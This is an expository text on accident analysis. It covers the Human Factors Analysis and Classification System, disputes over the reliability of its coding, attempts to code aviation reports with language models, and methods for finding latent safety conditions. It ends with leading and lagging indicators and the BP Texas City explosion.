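Investigators need consistent names for what they find so that they can compare accidents, but Reason's model does not supply them. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, two American human factors researchers, made this criticism in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2001), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest*. They wrote that Reason's theory "never defines what the holes in the cheese really are", so an investigator knows that each level has weaknesses but not what to look for. They addressed this with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a coding scheme that turns Reason's levels into categories.

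The first version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System was based on more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. It was then revised using data from the army, the air force and the civil aviation authorities. By 2001 analysts had applied it to about 1,000 military accidents.

### Four levels and 19 categories

The 2001 version had 17 categories. A later one added the physical and technological environment, which brought the total to 19.

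| Level | Categories, with examples |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors (missing a checklist item); decision errors (responding wrongly to an emergency); perceptual errors (misjudging height); routine violations; exceptional violations |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states (haste); adverse physiological states (illness); physical or mental limitations (too little time to react); crew resource mismanagement (failing to communicate); personal readiness (ignoring rest rules); physical environment (bad weather); technological environment (a confusing display) |
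| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision (providing no training); planned inappropriate operations (leaving too little time for rest); failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations (authorizing an unqualified crew) |
| Organizational influences | Resource management (excessive cost cutting); organizational climate (an unclear chain of command); organizational process (time pressure, poor procedures) |

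A routine violation is habitual, and people in authority tolerate it, as police often tolerate driving slightly over the speed limit. An exceptional violation, such as flying under a bridge, is an isolated, uncharacteristic act that managers do not condone.

Shappell and Wiegmann called the unsafe acts active failures and everything at the other three levels latent failures. This classifies failures by level, regardless of when they occur. In 1972 the crew of an airliner approaching Miami were so absorbed by a faulty landing-gear indicator that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Everglades, and 101 people died. Shappell and Wiegmann used the crash to illustrate poor crew coordination, which HFACS treats as a precondition and therefore as latent. But the crew stopped monitoring their instruments only in the last four minutes of the flight, which makes this an active failure by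 Reason's definition. The failures coded as latent in an HFACS database are therefore not all latent conditions in his sense.

### Coding one accident

In 1993 a Beech Super King Air 300 hit a mountain ridge near Winchester, Virginia, killing its three crew members, all FAA employees. They were flying under visual rules, which require a pilot to stay out of cloud, in weather that called for flying on instruments. The pilot in command had a history of inadequate performance and of breaking flight rules. In its statement of probable cause, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB criticized the pilot and listed four failures by FAA executives and managers. A coder might classify these findings as follows.

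| What the NTSB found | Likely HFACS category |
|---|---|
| The pilot did not stay in visual conditions over mountains | Routine violation, or decision error |
| Managers did not recognize and address pilots' performance problems | Failure to correct a known problem, or inadequate supervision |
| Managers did not remove pilots who fell below standard | Failure to correct a known problem |
| Managers did not establish effective leadership and oversight of flying | Inadequate supervision, or organizational process |
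| Managers did not set minimum standards for missions and performance | Organizational process |

Three of the five findings could fit more than one category. The pilot committed a violation if he knowingly flew on into cloud, and a decision error if he misjudged the weather. His record makes a violation more plausible, but it does not establish what he intended that day.

The scheme itself causes the other two difficulties. It lists "oversight" under organizational process and failing to provide oversight under inadequate supervision, so the same finding can be classified at either of the top two levels. It also lists failing to identify an at-risk pilot under "failure to correct a known problem", although a supervisor who has not identified the pilot doesn't know there is a problem.

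The table lists no preconditions because the NTSB mentioned none in its statement. HFACS counts overconfidence as an adverse mental state, but the only support for it in the statement is the outcome and the pilot's reputation.

In *A tool for Human Factors Accident Investigation, Classification and Risk Management*, Hendy (2003), a Canadian defence researcher, proposed a way to settle questions like the one about the pilot's intention. He observed that HFACS restates Reason's levels in largely equivalent terms. He also repeated an earlier criticism that Reason's model has no theory of how people process information, and so cannot predict when or why a latent failure will take effect. In Hendy's method, the investigator asks what the operator perceived, what the operator was trying to achieve and what action followed before choosing a category. At Winchester, the answers would separate a violation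 from an error, but with all three crew members dead, there might not have been evidence to answer the questions.

### Do coders agree?

If two people can code the same accident differently, a trend in the codes may reflect who did the coding. In 2005 the US armed forces agreed to use a version of HFACS that divides its categories into 147 detailed "nanocodes". *HFACS with an additional level of granularity* (O'Connor, 2008) tested this version on 123 navy and marine aviators who were training to be safety officers. After two hours of instruction in the scheme, each read a summary of one of two real accidents and selected the codes they thought applied.

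O'Connor measured agreement on each code with a statistic called r<sub>wg</sub>, which compares the spread of the coders' answers with the spread that random answers would produce. For a yes-or-no choice it comes to approximately

r<sub>wg</sub> = (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of coders who selected the code. It is 0 when they split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. O'Connor took 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of coders to answer alike.

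Across the two accidents, 17 of the codes were each selected by at least half the aviators, but none reached the agreement threshold of 0.6. The closest was inadequate command oversight, which 88% selected, with a score of 0.56. "Checklist error" scored only 0.16, although 71% selected it. Agreement was much higher on the codes that most aviators rejected, with 72% of these reaching the threshold in one accident and 88% in the other.

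The threshold is strict. When 82% of the aviators chose "extreme violation", which many people would call a consensus, the score was only 0.39. But the aviators also did poorly when compared with two experts who had coded the same accidents and selected 47 codes in all. The aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on 15 of those codes and significantly less often than chance on 17.

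O'Connor suspected that coders were choosing between codes that overlap. For instance, the official definition of "complacency" includes "an attitude of overconfidence", and "overconfidence" is a separate code. He recommended cutting the number of codes by at least a third and training coders for longer. He acknowledged that a real naval accident board has at least five members, who can discuss the evidence, whereas the aviators in his study worked alone from a written summary.

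### Why percentage agreement misleads

Suppose two coders each select ten of the 147 codes for an accident, and four of their selections match. They disagree about 12 codes and agree about the other 135, so their percentage agreement is 92%. But neither coder selected 131 of those 135, which include codes for factors absent from the accident, such as illness or equipment failure. They agree on only four of the 16 codes that at least one of them selected, or 25%.

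A statistic called *kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Two coders who each picked ten codes at random would still agree about 87% of the time, mostly on codes to leave out. Kappa is the coders' improvement over chance, as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

κ = (0.918 − 0.873) ÷ (1 − 0.873) ≈ 0.36.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.6 as substantial agreement. This pair's kappa is well below that, even though they agreed on 92% of the codes.

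This problem was central to a dispute over the whole body of evidence. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), two of whom had invented HFACS, reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Agreement was better when coders had more training and when organizations made fewer changes to the original scheme.

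Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal. He counted only six papers that had specifically examined reliability, and wrote that five of them had found HFACS unreliable. Three of the five had tested the version with nanocodes. The review listed them as finding HFACS reliable because their overall agreement was high, although according to the papers, this was because coders rejected codes that plainly did not apply. By then the Air Force had stopped using HFACS for its less serious ground accidents because it was unreliable.

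Shappell replied that nanocodes "are not HFACS" but additions that each organization makes for itself, and that reducing their number would have been wiser than abandoning the framework. This is a reasonable answer to the three nanocode studies, but it does not address the other three papers on Burnham's list, which tested HFACS itself. Two of those papers found it unreliable, and the one that found it reliable had only two coders.

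Shappell also pointed to a later and larger study, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues. He said it had shown acceptable reliability among properly trained coders. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues reported substantial agreement among three analysts who coded problems observed during heart operations.

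| Study | Coders | Training | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 123 naval aviators | 2 hours | Accident summaries, using 147 nanocodes | No commonly selected code reached an r<sub>wg</sub> of 0.6 |
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 safety professionals | 2-day workshops | 95 separate causal factors, five for each of the 19 categories | Acceptable, according to Shappell |
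| Cohen and colleagues (surgery) | 3 analysts | Trained | Observations from operating theatres | Kappa of about 0.64 |

The better results came from people with more training and fewer categories to choose from, as the 2015 review would predict. But Ergai and colleagues also gave their coders an easier task. Someone had already picked the causal factors out of the accident reports, so the coders only had to sort them. A coder who starts from a whole report must first decide what counts as a factor, and Shappell himself named this extra step as one reason some studies had found low agreement. His evidence supports the claim that trained people usually put the same statement in the same category, but it does not show that they would find the same causes in the same accident.

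### Associations between levels

With enough coded accidents, researchers can check whether failures at one level tend to accompany failures at another. In the best-known example, published in 2006, Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris analysed 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and reported associations between categories at different levels. According to O'Connor, their coders had ten hours of training and were better prepared than the naval aviators.

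Reason's account predicts such associations. If organizational failings lead to poor supervision, and poor supervision to unsafe acts, all three should often appear in the same accident. But they could also appear together because some investigations are more thorough than others and find more failings at every level.

Suppose an air force has 200 accident reports, half from full inquiries and half from brief ones. The full inquiries record a failure of organizational process in 60% of cases and inadequate supervision in 60%, and the brief ones record each in 10%. Suppose also that the two failings are unrelated, so that within each kind of report they coincide only by chance. The totals for all 200 reports are as follows.

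| | Inadequate supervision coded | Not coded |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational process coded | 37 | 33 |
| Not coded | 33 | 97 |

Inadequate supervision appears in 53% of the reports that mention organizational process and in 25% of the others. A researcher would find a strong association between the two failings, with an odds ratio of 3.3. Neither failing made the other more likely, and the association arises entirely because some investigators searched more thoroughly than others.

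Coders can also create associations between levels. At Winchester the finding about oversight fitted a category at each of the top two levels, and a coder who entered it under both would have created an association from a single fact. A routine violation is by definition one that authority tolerates, so Shappell and Wiegmann advise investigators who find one to look further up the supervisory chain for whoever is not enforcing the rules. If investigators follow this advice, routine violations will tend to appear alongside supervisory failures in the database even if supervision was no worse in those units.

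The associations in Taiwan may still be real. Poor supervision probably leads to more unsafe acts, and both explanations could be true. To separate them, researchers could compare only reports of similar length and depth. For a stronger test, they could take the evidence about the organization from budgets, rosters and audits that predate the accident, and have different people code the pilots' actions without seeing that evidence. As with the nuclear industry figures, they would also need the same information about squadrons that had no accidents.

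### Organizations, or what investigators wrote about them

How often coders use the upper two levels, supervision and organization, depends heavily on the material they are coding. The two experts in O'Connor's study placed 14 of their 47 codes (30%) at these levels. O'Connor had chosen the accidents partly because they had a range of human causes and detailed summaries. In general aviation, which covers private flying and most other flights outside the airlines and the military, recent attempts to automate HFACS have left out both levels because the reports rarely mention them.

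Some of this difference is to be expected, because a private pilot flying alone has no supervisor or head office, so there may be no failures to find at the upper levels. But the pilot still depends on a manufacturer, a flying school and a regulator, which an investigator with a small budget may never examine.

The coding rules make it impossible to tell these cases apart afterwards. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity* (2026), a study of Korean accident reports that used eight categories of its own, describes a typical rule. The researchers coded a factor as present if the report explicitly identified it as a cause or contributor, and as absent otherwise. "Absent" therefore covers organizations that investigators examined and found sound, organizations they never examined, and organizations whose faults they left out of the report.

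Even when a factor is coded as present, its level in the classification may depend on someone's job title. The Korean study's example of deficient managerial control is a station operations manager who handled a train's entry without following the regulations, and the train derailed. This could have been a violation at the sharp end by someone whose title was manager.

An HFACS database is therefore a record of what investigators concluded. A navy could use it to find out which problems its accident boards report most often, or whether they ever examine budgets. But if the navy gave its boards more time and the share of organizational codes rose from 10% to 20%, the increase would not show that its management had become worse.

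### Coding reports with language models

Human coders are slow, and the NTSB's files contain thousands of general aviation accidents. Researchers have begun to use language models to code them.

Liu (2025), in *LLM-Driven Life-Cycle Accident Investigation in General Aviation*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 835 accidents, using accounts mainly from the pilots. Liu got the best results by asking the model, one question at a time, whether the pilot had done something unsafe, what kind of act it was, and whether each of seven preconditions had contributed. Liu judged the answers against codes that two human factors experts had derived from the NTSB's findings.

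The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true codes that the model found with the share of its codes that were right. A perfect score is 100.

| Level | Category | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors | 90 |
| | Decision errors | 62 |
| | Violations | 30 |
| Preconditions | Physical environment | 74 |
| | Physical condition of the pilot | 59 |
| | Training and experience | 49 |
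| | State of mind | 47 |
| | Planning and communication | 40 |
| | Mental awareness | 33 |
| | Technological environment | 30 |

The average score is 61 for unsafe acts and 47 for preconditions. Models that code drone incidents at all four levels show the same decline, scoring highest on unsafe acts and lowest on organizational influences. Liu suggests that pilots are reluctant to admit to breaking a rule or preparing badly, which would explain some of the low scores.

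Violations also show how misleading accuracy can be. When Liu put all the questions to the model at once, it was right about violations in 97% of accidents but had an F1 score of zero. The published figures imply that only 17 of the 835 accidents involved a violation, and that the model missed all 17 and reported six that had not occurred. A program that always answered "no" would have been right in 98% of accidents.

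Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for this task. The model produced six answers for each accident, and a program scored them, rewarding correct codes and penalizing codes that do not exist. The training made high-scoring answers more likely. On a test set of 100 accidents, the trained model gave exactly the right set of codes for 18%, up from 4% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, without special training, did so for 7%.

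Both models assigned at least one correct code in 88% of accidents, but this is weak evidence that they classify accidents well. About 85% of the accidents in Liu's sample, which came from the same collection, involved a skill-based error, so a program that always assigned that code would have scored almost as well.

Newer models would probably do better on all these tests, but a better score would mean only that a model matched the experts' codes more closely, and those codes depend on what the NTSB chose to investigate. A model cannot identify a cut in a flying school's budget from a pilot's account of a bad landing if the account doesn't mention it. A model could still help to settle the question about associations between levels. If the same program coded every report in the same way, differences between coders could not explain a difference between full and brief inquiries. Any such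 difference would have to come from the accidents or from how investigators had written them up.

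## Searching for latent conditions before an accident

An HFACS database contains only the weaknesses that investigators found after something had gone wrong. Reason wanted organizations to find them earlier. In 1990 he observed that most companies counted accidents and injuries, but these counts recorded events only after managers had failed to prevent them. Some companies could also audit unsafe acts, though the results usually reached only junior supervisors. Very few had a regular source of information about latent failures. He believed they could have one because he assumed that people with enough access and knowledge could assess a system's latent failures.

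In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), Richard Cook, a doctor at the University of Chicago, was much less hopeful. He argued that complex systems inevitably run with many flaws. No single flaw is enough to cause a disaster, so staff treat each one as minor, and it is hard to see beforehand how it might contribute to an accident. The flaws also keep changing, partly because people try to remove them. After an accident, reviewers nearly always find that the system had come close to disaster before. Cook thought that people who conclude from this that staff should have recognized the danger usually have a naive idea of how such systems work.

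Both men thought every complex system has latent weaknesses and that blocking the last unsafe act does little good. They disagreed about how much anyone can learn by looking for the weaknesses in advance. Suppose a hospital has 50 weaknesses, and any three of them together could cause a death. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, far too many to study, so Cook is right that nobody could say which three will combine. But repairing any one weakness eliminates 1,176 of those sets, or 6%. A search can therefore reduce the risk without predicting any particular accident, provided the repairs don't create new weaknesses.

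Cook argued that the remedies people adopt after an accident usually make a system more complex and its parts more dependent on one another, and that new technology can replace frequent small failures with rare, much larger ones. But he went too far in claiming that the same accident is very unlikely to happen again because the pattern of flaws is always changing. The fatal spinal injections and the oil losses at Eastern Air Lines both happened repeatedly, for much the same reasons.

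There is good evidence that search methods find weaknesses, less evidence that fixing those weaknesses changes working conditions, and very little evidence that fewer people then come to harm.

### Asking railway and maintenance staff

The most direct method is to ask the people who do the work. They rate how often problems such as missing tools, unworkable procedures and short staffing interfere with their jobs, and the averages show managers which problems interfere most often. Reason helped develop several of these instruments, including the Tripod-Delta questionnaire for the oil company Shell, REVIEW for British Rail, and Managing Engineering Safety Health (MESH) for aircraft maintenance.

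*Latent Failures in the Hangar* (Hobbs, 2004) describes the Maintenance Environment Questionnaire, which grew out of a checklist that more than 1,200 maintenance engineers had completed. It covers procedures, equipment, supervision, knowledge, time pressure, coordination, fatigue, and the defences that should catch mistakes. Managers receive a score for each of these eight areas.

In an Australian survey of licensed aircraft engineers, over 90% had done a job without the correct tools or equipment. More than 30% had decided in the previous year to skip a functional check or an engine run, and more than 30% had signed off a task before finishing it. Accident files could not have shown how common these practices were, because they leave out the many jobs that ended safely.

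The answers also seem to be related to safety. According to Hobbs, mechanics who report breaking more rules are more likely to have been involved in incidents affecting an aircraft's airworthiness. Signal, van den Berg and Mulrine (2019), in *Personal and work factors that predict fatigue-related errors in aircraft maintenance engineering*, found that 22% of the maintenance staff they surveyed had made an error in the past month because they were tired. Staff whose rosters had changed unexpectedly were more likely to report such an error. An unstable roster is a latent condition that managers could correct. These studies suggest which weaknesses matter, but they don't show that fixing them prevents incidents, because they compared individual workers, not workplaces before and after a correction.

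Hobbs also wrote that time pressure, poor documentation and night shifts are so well known that they can hardly be called latent. The truly latent problems tend to be traps in particular tasks. On one type of jet, for example, mechanics have to disconnect some air lines to reach another component, and they sometimes forget to reconnect them. On some aircraft, a spacer sticks to the old wheel when a mechanic removes it, and the mechanic fits the new wheel without one. A questionnaire about equipment and procedures in general would probably miss both traps. It would also miss a mistake that nobody had noticed, such as the faulty repair to a Boeing 747's rear pressure bulkhead that held for seven years before it failed and caused the deadliest single-aircraft accident in history.

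Watching people work could reveal some of these traps. *The development and deployment of a maintenance operations safety survey* describes a trial in which seven expert observers made 56 observations of routine maintenance checks at four stations. But observation is slow and can easily miss rare problems. If a trap catches someone in one check out of 100, observers have a 57% chance of never seeing it happen in 56 checks.

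### Fixing what a survey found in an operating department

Few researchers have fixed the problems a survey identified and then measured the result. In *Patient safety in the operating room*, Van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues (2012) did so at a Dutch university hospital, using a second university hospital for comparison.

Their questionnaire contained 51 statements about 11 "latent risk factors", such as whether the department had enough experienced staff. Staff at both hospitals completed it twice, 18 months apart. In between, the first hospital worked on three factors that had scored poorly and worried its staff: material resources, training and staffing. It standardized its equipment, replaced old items, wrote manuals to a common design and taught everyone to use the equipment. To keep nurses from leaving, it gave staff more say in decisions and more control over their work. It also trained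 more new staff.

The table gives the average scores of the staff who answered both times (62 staff at the first hospital and 40 at the second). Staff rated the three risk factors from 1 to 4, where higher is better, and the frequency of incidents from 1 to 6, where lower is better.

| | Hospital with the programme | Comparison hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Material resources | 2.60 → 2.73 | 2.51 → 2.50 |
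| Staffing | 2.70 → 2.81 | 2.72 → 2.58 |
| Training | 2.72 → 2.80 | 2.77 → 2.74 |
| How often staff thought incidents happened | 3.93 → 3.53 | 3.96 → 3.88 |

The differences between the hospitals were statistically significant for everything in the table except training. The researchers suspected that their training programme had treated a symptom, because it taught people to use the equipment without correcting how the department organized training. The project was designed to avoid the tokenism that Reason warned against, but this is a mild form of it.

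The study is reasonable evidence that acting on a survey can improve working conditions, at least as staff perceive them. But the improvements were small, and more than half of the difference on staffing arose because the comparison hospital got worse. Staff at the first hospital knew about the programme, which included a safety symposium and a monthly newsletter, and this may have made their answers more favourable. Because the study compared only two hospitals, any other change at either one could also have affected the result.

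The incident reports are harder to interpret. Staff at the first hospital filed 250 in the year before the programme and 629 in the year after. The researchers attributed the increase to a new online reporting system and greater willingness to report, which is plausible, since staff also thought that incidents had become less common. They also took a fall in the share of reported incidents with technical causes, from 8.8% to 3.7%, as a sign that the new equipment had helped. But the number of these reports barely changed, from about 22 to about 23. If staff had become equally more willing to report every kind of incident, the same number of technical incidents would have produced about 55 reports, so the actual number of technical incidents would have fallen by more than half. If most of the additional reports concerned minor human errors that staff had previously ignored, the number of technical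 incidents may not have changed. The study did not measure harm to patients.

The study provides some evidence about Cook's claim that latent failures change constantly. At the comparison hospital, where nobody intervened, ten of the 11 risk factors changed by 0.06 points or less in 18 months. Individual flaws may have come and gone without changing those averages much, but the general types of weakness that Reason wanted managers to correct lasted long enough for a survey to be useful.

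### Rehearsing emergencies on the ward

In an *in situ simulation*, staff rehearse an emergency in their own ward or operating theatre, using their usual equipment and a manikin in place of the patient. If nobody can find the defibrillator, staff discover a latent condition without anyone being hurt. This partly answers Cook, because the organizers deliberately supply a local trigger and staff can see what an apparently minor flaw leads to.

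Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues staged unannounced cardiac arrests for *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* and found almost one system error per simulation. They judged that most of these errors made the treatment worse, for example by delaying it.

Other teams have reported very different rates. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* describes 74 simulations over two years that revealed 106 different threats, or 1.43 per simulation. They included needles of the wrong size in an emergency kit and confusion about who was leading the team. *Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department*, from a teaching hospital in Nepal, reports 10.45 threats per simulation. It also cites a 2013 study of 90 simulations in a city emergency department that found one threat per 1.2 simulations. The highest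 of these rates is more than 12 times the lowest, but part of the difference may come from how teams count threats rather than how dangerous the hospitals were. The team that found 106 threats had merged hundreds of observations to remove duplicates, which another team might have counted separately.

These studies are good evidence that simulations find real weaknesses, because showing that a kit contains the wrong needles doesn't require a comparison group. But hospitals may not correct the weaknesses that simulations find. Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, followed up threats that staff in New Zealand hospitals had found during a national training programme. After three months, the local organizers reported that 28% of 278 threats had been resolved. The table leaves out five threats that fitted none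 of the main categories.

| Kind of threat | Number found | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 46 | 48% |
| Physical environment | 33 | 42% |
| Organizational | 19 | 32% |
| Tasks | 51 | 27% |
| Staff | 47 | 23% |
| Teamwork | 77 | 12% |

Even 28% may be too high. The organizers had listed 885 threats, but the researchers obtained follow-up reports on fewer than a third. If hospitals resolved none of the others, the true figure would be about 9%.

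The researchers also scored each threat by how much harm it could do and how likely it was to recur. They rated more than half of the 278 as high or extreme risks and none as low. Hospitals resolved 32% of the extreme risks, 30% of the high ones and 26% of the moderate ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. It mattered more whether the staff who found a problem could fix it themselves. They could label a cupboard or buy a vest to identify the team leader. But they needed the blood bank's cooperation to change how the emergency department ordered blood for a patient who was bleeding heavily, and a nurse in one department had little influence over doctors in another. Managers who could have helped were often too busy. Some organizers described a risk of burnout from repeatedly raising the same problem.

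These results support Cook's view that latent failures are hard to eradicate, though he attributed this mostly to cost and the difficulty of recognizing which flaws matter. In New Zealand, staff often knew what was wrong but lacked the authority to change it.

Evidence about harm is scarce. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, a review of a decade of research, includes a study in which harm to mothers and babies around the time of birth fell at a hospital that combined repeated simulations with quick improvements to its procedures. The study also included hospitals without the programme. The fall in harm is the most encouraging result of its kind here, but the study can't show whether patients benefited from the improved procedures or from the staff's extra practice.

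A much larger trial introduced the New Zealand programme to the country's public hospitals in stages and covered more than 436,000 operations. After the programme began, patients spent an average of 0.12 more days, or about three hours, alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. The researchers could not separate the effect of the training from other changes over the same years. Only 41% of eligible staff had taken part, which would have diluted any benefit.

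Simulations can also disrupt patient care, because they occupy staff who would otherwise be treating people. *IN SITU*, a study of 18 simulations in the emergency department of a trauma centre, found that more patients left without being seen after unannounced simulations than after announced ones. Only five of the 18 were unannounced, so a larger study may not find the same difference, but a hospital that runs unannounced simulations has reason to check for it.

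### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an error or other event that could have caused harm but did not. Reports of near misses can reveal latent conditions with little effort, because the triggers occur in ordinary work and don't have to be staged. They can also reveal the traps in particular tasks, which Hobbs thought were the hardest to find. If three mechanics report that they almost fitted a wheel without its spacer, a manager can change the procedure before another mechanic omits it.

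The method's weakness is that people often don't report mistakes. Hobbs found that some companies suspended mechanics without pay or dismissed them for common mistakes such as leaving an oil cap loose. In the Australian survey, more than 60% of engineers had corrected a colleague's error without recording it. Airlines had also begun to contract out maintenance, and an outside firm may fear losing the contract if it reports its mistakes.

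People also fix problems and move on because they are busy. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* cites a study by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals deal with obstacles such as broken equipment and missing supplies. On 93% of occasions the nurses found a short-term solution that let them continue caring for the patient but left the cause in place. When they asked for help, they often asked another nurse rather than somebody with the power to correct the problem. Managers would therefore have heard little about the weaknesses that their nurses dealt with every day.

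The Dutch hospital showed that an easier system and regular feedback can produce many more reports. But reports achieve little if managers treat each one as one mechanic's mistake, as they did at Eastern Air Lines. Some of the organizers whom Weller and colleagues interviewed had entered their findings in their hospital's incident system, but learned that committees might not give a problem priority unless someone had been harmed. Such a committee loses the main advantage of near-miss reports, which is that they arrive before anyone is harmed.

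Near-miss reports therefore reveal weaknesses, but their effect on working conditions depends on who reads them and what those readers do next. The Dutch study cannot show whether reporting reduced harm, because the hospital introduced its new reporting system along with better equipment and changes to staffing.

### "Error wisdom"

Reason came to think that searching for latent conditions would never be enough. He wrote in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness* that nurses and junior doctors have little opportunity to improve a hospital's defences but still have to treat patients in the hospital as it is. He proposed teaching them "error wisdom", the ability to recognize a dangerous combination of conditions and step back from it.

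Reason's method uses three imaginary buckets. The first holds problems with the person, such as tiredness or inexperience. The second holds problems with the situation, such as interruptions or missing equipment. The third holds features of the task that make mistakes more likely, such as a step near the end that is easy to forget. Before starting, the nurse or doctor rates each bucket from 1 to 3 and adds the ratings. Reason suggested treating a total of six or more as a warning.

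He developed the idea after studying the fatal spinal injection at Nottingham. The supervising doctor was new to his post and not yet meant to be doing clinical work. He had no senior colleague nearby, and the patient had arrived unexpectedly. Each of these conditions alone might have seemed unimportant, but the doctor could have recognized the combination without knowing that the package contained the wrong drug.

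The threshold of six is low, however. A nurse who gives every bucket the middle rating reaches it, and 17 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings add up to six or more. Nobody knows how often each combination would occur in practice, but on an understaffed ward a nurse might score six or more for much of the shift, and she cannot step back from most of her work.

In 2005 Britain's National Patient Safety Agency began developing training based on the buckets, mainly for nurses. In one exercise, the nurses compared two videos of the same situation, one in which the danger grew and one in which it receded. Their feedback was mostly very positive, but some people saw the training as a retreat from the system approach, which Reason called a misperception.

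The objection deserves more weight than that. Reason had argued for years that front-line workers inherit defects that others created, and he was now asking the same workers to compensate for them. Once a hospital has taught nurses to foresee danger, managers can blame a nurse for failing to foresee it. The New Zealand interviews also suggest that noticing a problem is of limited use to someone without the authority to act on it.

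Reason's examples show that a person's authority affects whether others act on their warnings. During one heart operation on a baby, a scrub nurse told the surgeon several times that a swab was missing, but he ignored her. She eventually refused to pass him any more instruments, so he had to stop and find the swab, which was pressing on an artery. Her foresight protected the baby only because the surgeon could not continue without her help.

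Reason accepted that urging staff to be wise would not work by itself. Managers also had to give staff permission to stop and ask for help, and had to act on what staff noticed. He cited Australia's Western Mining Corporation, where supervisors asked workers every day about times they had stopped to think and then acted. Supervisors reported these at weekly management meetings, and managers dealt with any that had wider significance and told the workers what they had done. When managers follow up in this way, error wisdom becomes another way to find latent conditions, and part of the burden returns to the people who can remove them.

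He also recognized that it could have the opposite effect, because if nurses became better at coping with problems on the spot, managers might never hear about them. He predicted that a few well-publicized accidents would then lead people to treat front-line staff as the main hazard again. He supported the training with individual accidents and rescues and with the nurses' favourable opinion of it, but he did not compare harm on wards with and without the training.

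## Leading and lagging safety indicators

Surveys, rehearsals and near-miss reports reveal particular weaknesses, but senior managers also want figures they can follow from month to month. In 1990 Reason described four feedback loops that could supply these figures by carrying information to an organization's decision makers from different stages in the development of an accident. Loop 1 carries counts of accidents and injuries, and loop 2 carries the results of auditing unsafe acts. Loops 3 and 4 would carry information about latent failures further upstream, in people's working conditions and in the management of departments.

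He argued that executives were receiving lopsided information. Production figures arrive quickly and are usually unambiguous, whereas safety feedback is intermittent, often deceptive, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident.

In current safety terminology, a *lagging indicator*, such as an injury rate, measures harm that has already happened, while a *leading indicator* measures the state of defences or working conditions before harm occurs. Loop 1 carries lagging indicators and the other three loops carry leading ones, but the distinction is harder to apply than it looks.

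### Is a small gas leak leading or lagging?

The same measure can be a leading or a lagging indicator, depending on what it is used to assess. A refinery might count how often its pipe joints leak small amounts of gas that drift away without catching fire. This count is a leading indicator of explosion risk, because the leaks come before any harm, but a lagging indicator of the maintenance department's performance, because maintenance was supposed to prevent them.

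Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found this confusion in two influential documents. One was the report of a panel that BP set up under former US secretary of state James Baker after an explosion at its Texas City refinery. The panel described lagging indicators as measures of harm, but gave as an example the number of unexpected leaks, most of which harm nobody. The other was *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Hopkins showed that the guide classified the same measures in three different ways.

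| Measure | By the guide's formal definition | By most of its examples | By whether it measures effort or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Share of alarms that fail when tested | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Number of alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

Under the formal definition, a fault counts towards a leading or a lagging indicator depending on how people discover it. A leaking joint counts towards a leading indicator if an inspector finds it on a routine round, but towards a lagging one if a passing worker smells gas an hour before the round.

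Hopkins concluded that the labels "leading" and "lagging" matter little. A useful indicator shows how well the controls are working and counts events that happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A regulator can follow the death rate of a whole industry, but a single site may go for years without a death, so its managers need to count something more frequent. He advised companies to start with failures in use and move upstream only as far as they must to find enough events to count. He ranked measures of effort last, because a plant can be late with its tests while all its equipment works, or complete every test on time and find that much of the equipment is faulty.

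Hopkins is right about the labels, but his advice is more useful for measuring safety than for fixing problems. A manager who sees the number of leaks rising knows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in training, purchasing or maintenance. Reason wanted the upstream loops so that managers could find the fault. Some warnings also make poor indicators because they happen too rarely to count, though Hopkins agrees that companies must look for them. For example, before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, part of the plant became unusually cold, and staff should have treated this as a warning.

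### A good injury record at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Relief valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and exploded at 1:20 p.m. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

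All the dead were in or near trailers that BP had provided for contractors, some as close as 121 feet to the unit. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) lists several conditions that existed long before the explosion. The unit had a history of leaks and fires. BP had cut spending on training, fire drills and major maintenance shutdowns, and some employees in key jobs had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row.

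The refinery's injury rate, however, was a third of the industry average. It fell so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus. Three people died at the site that year, two of them because of the refining process, but Hopkins notes that the injury rate excluded deaths.

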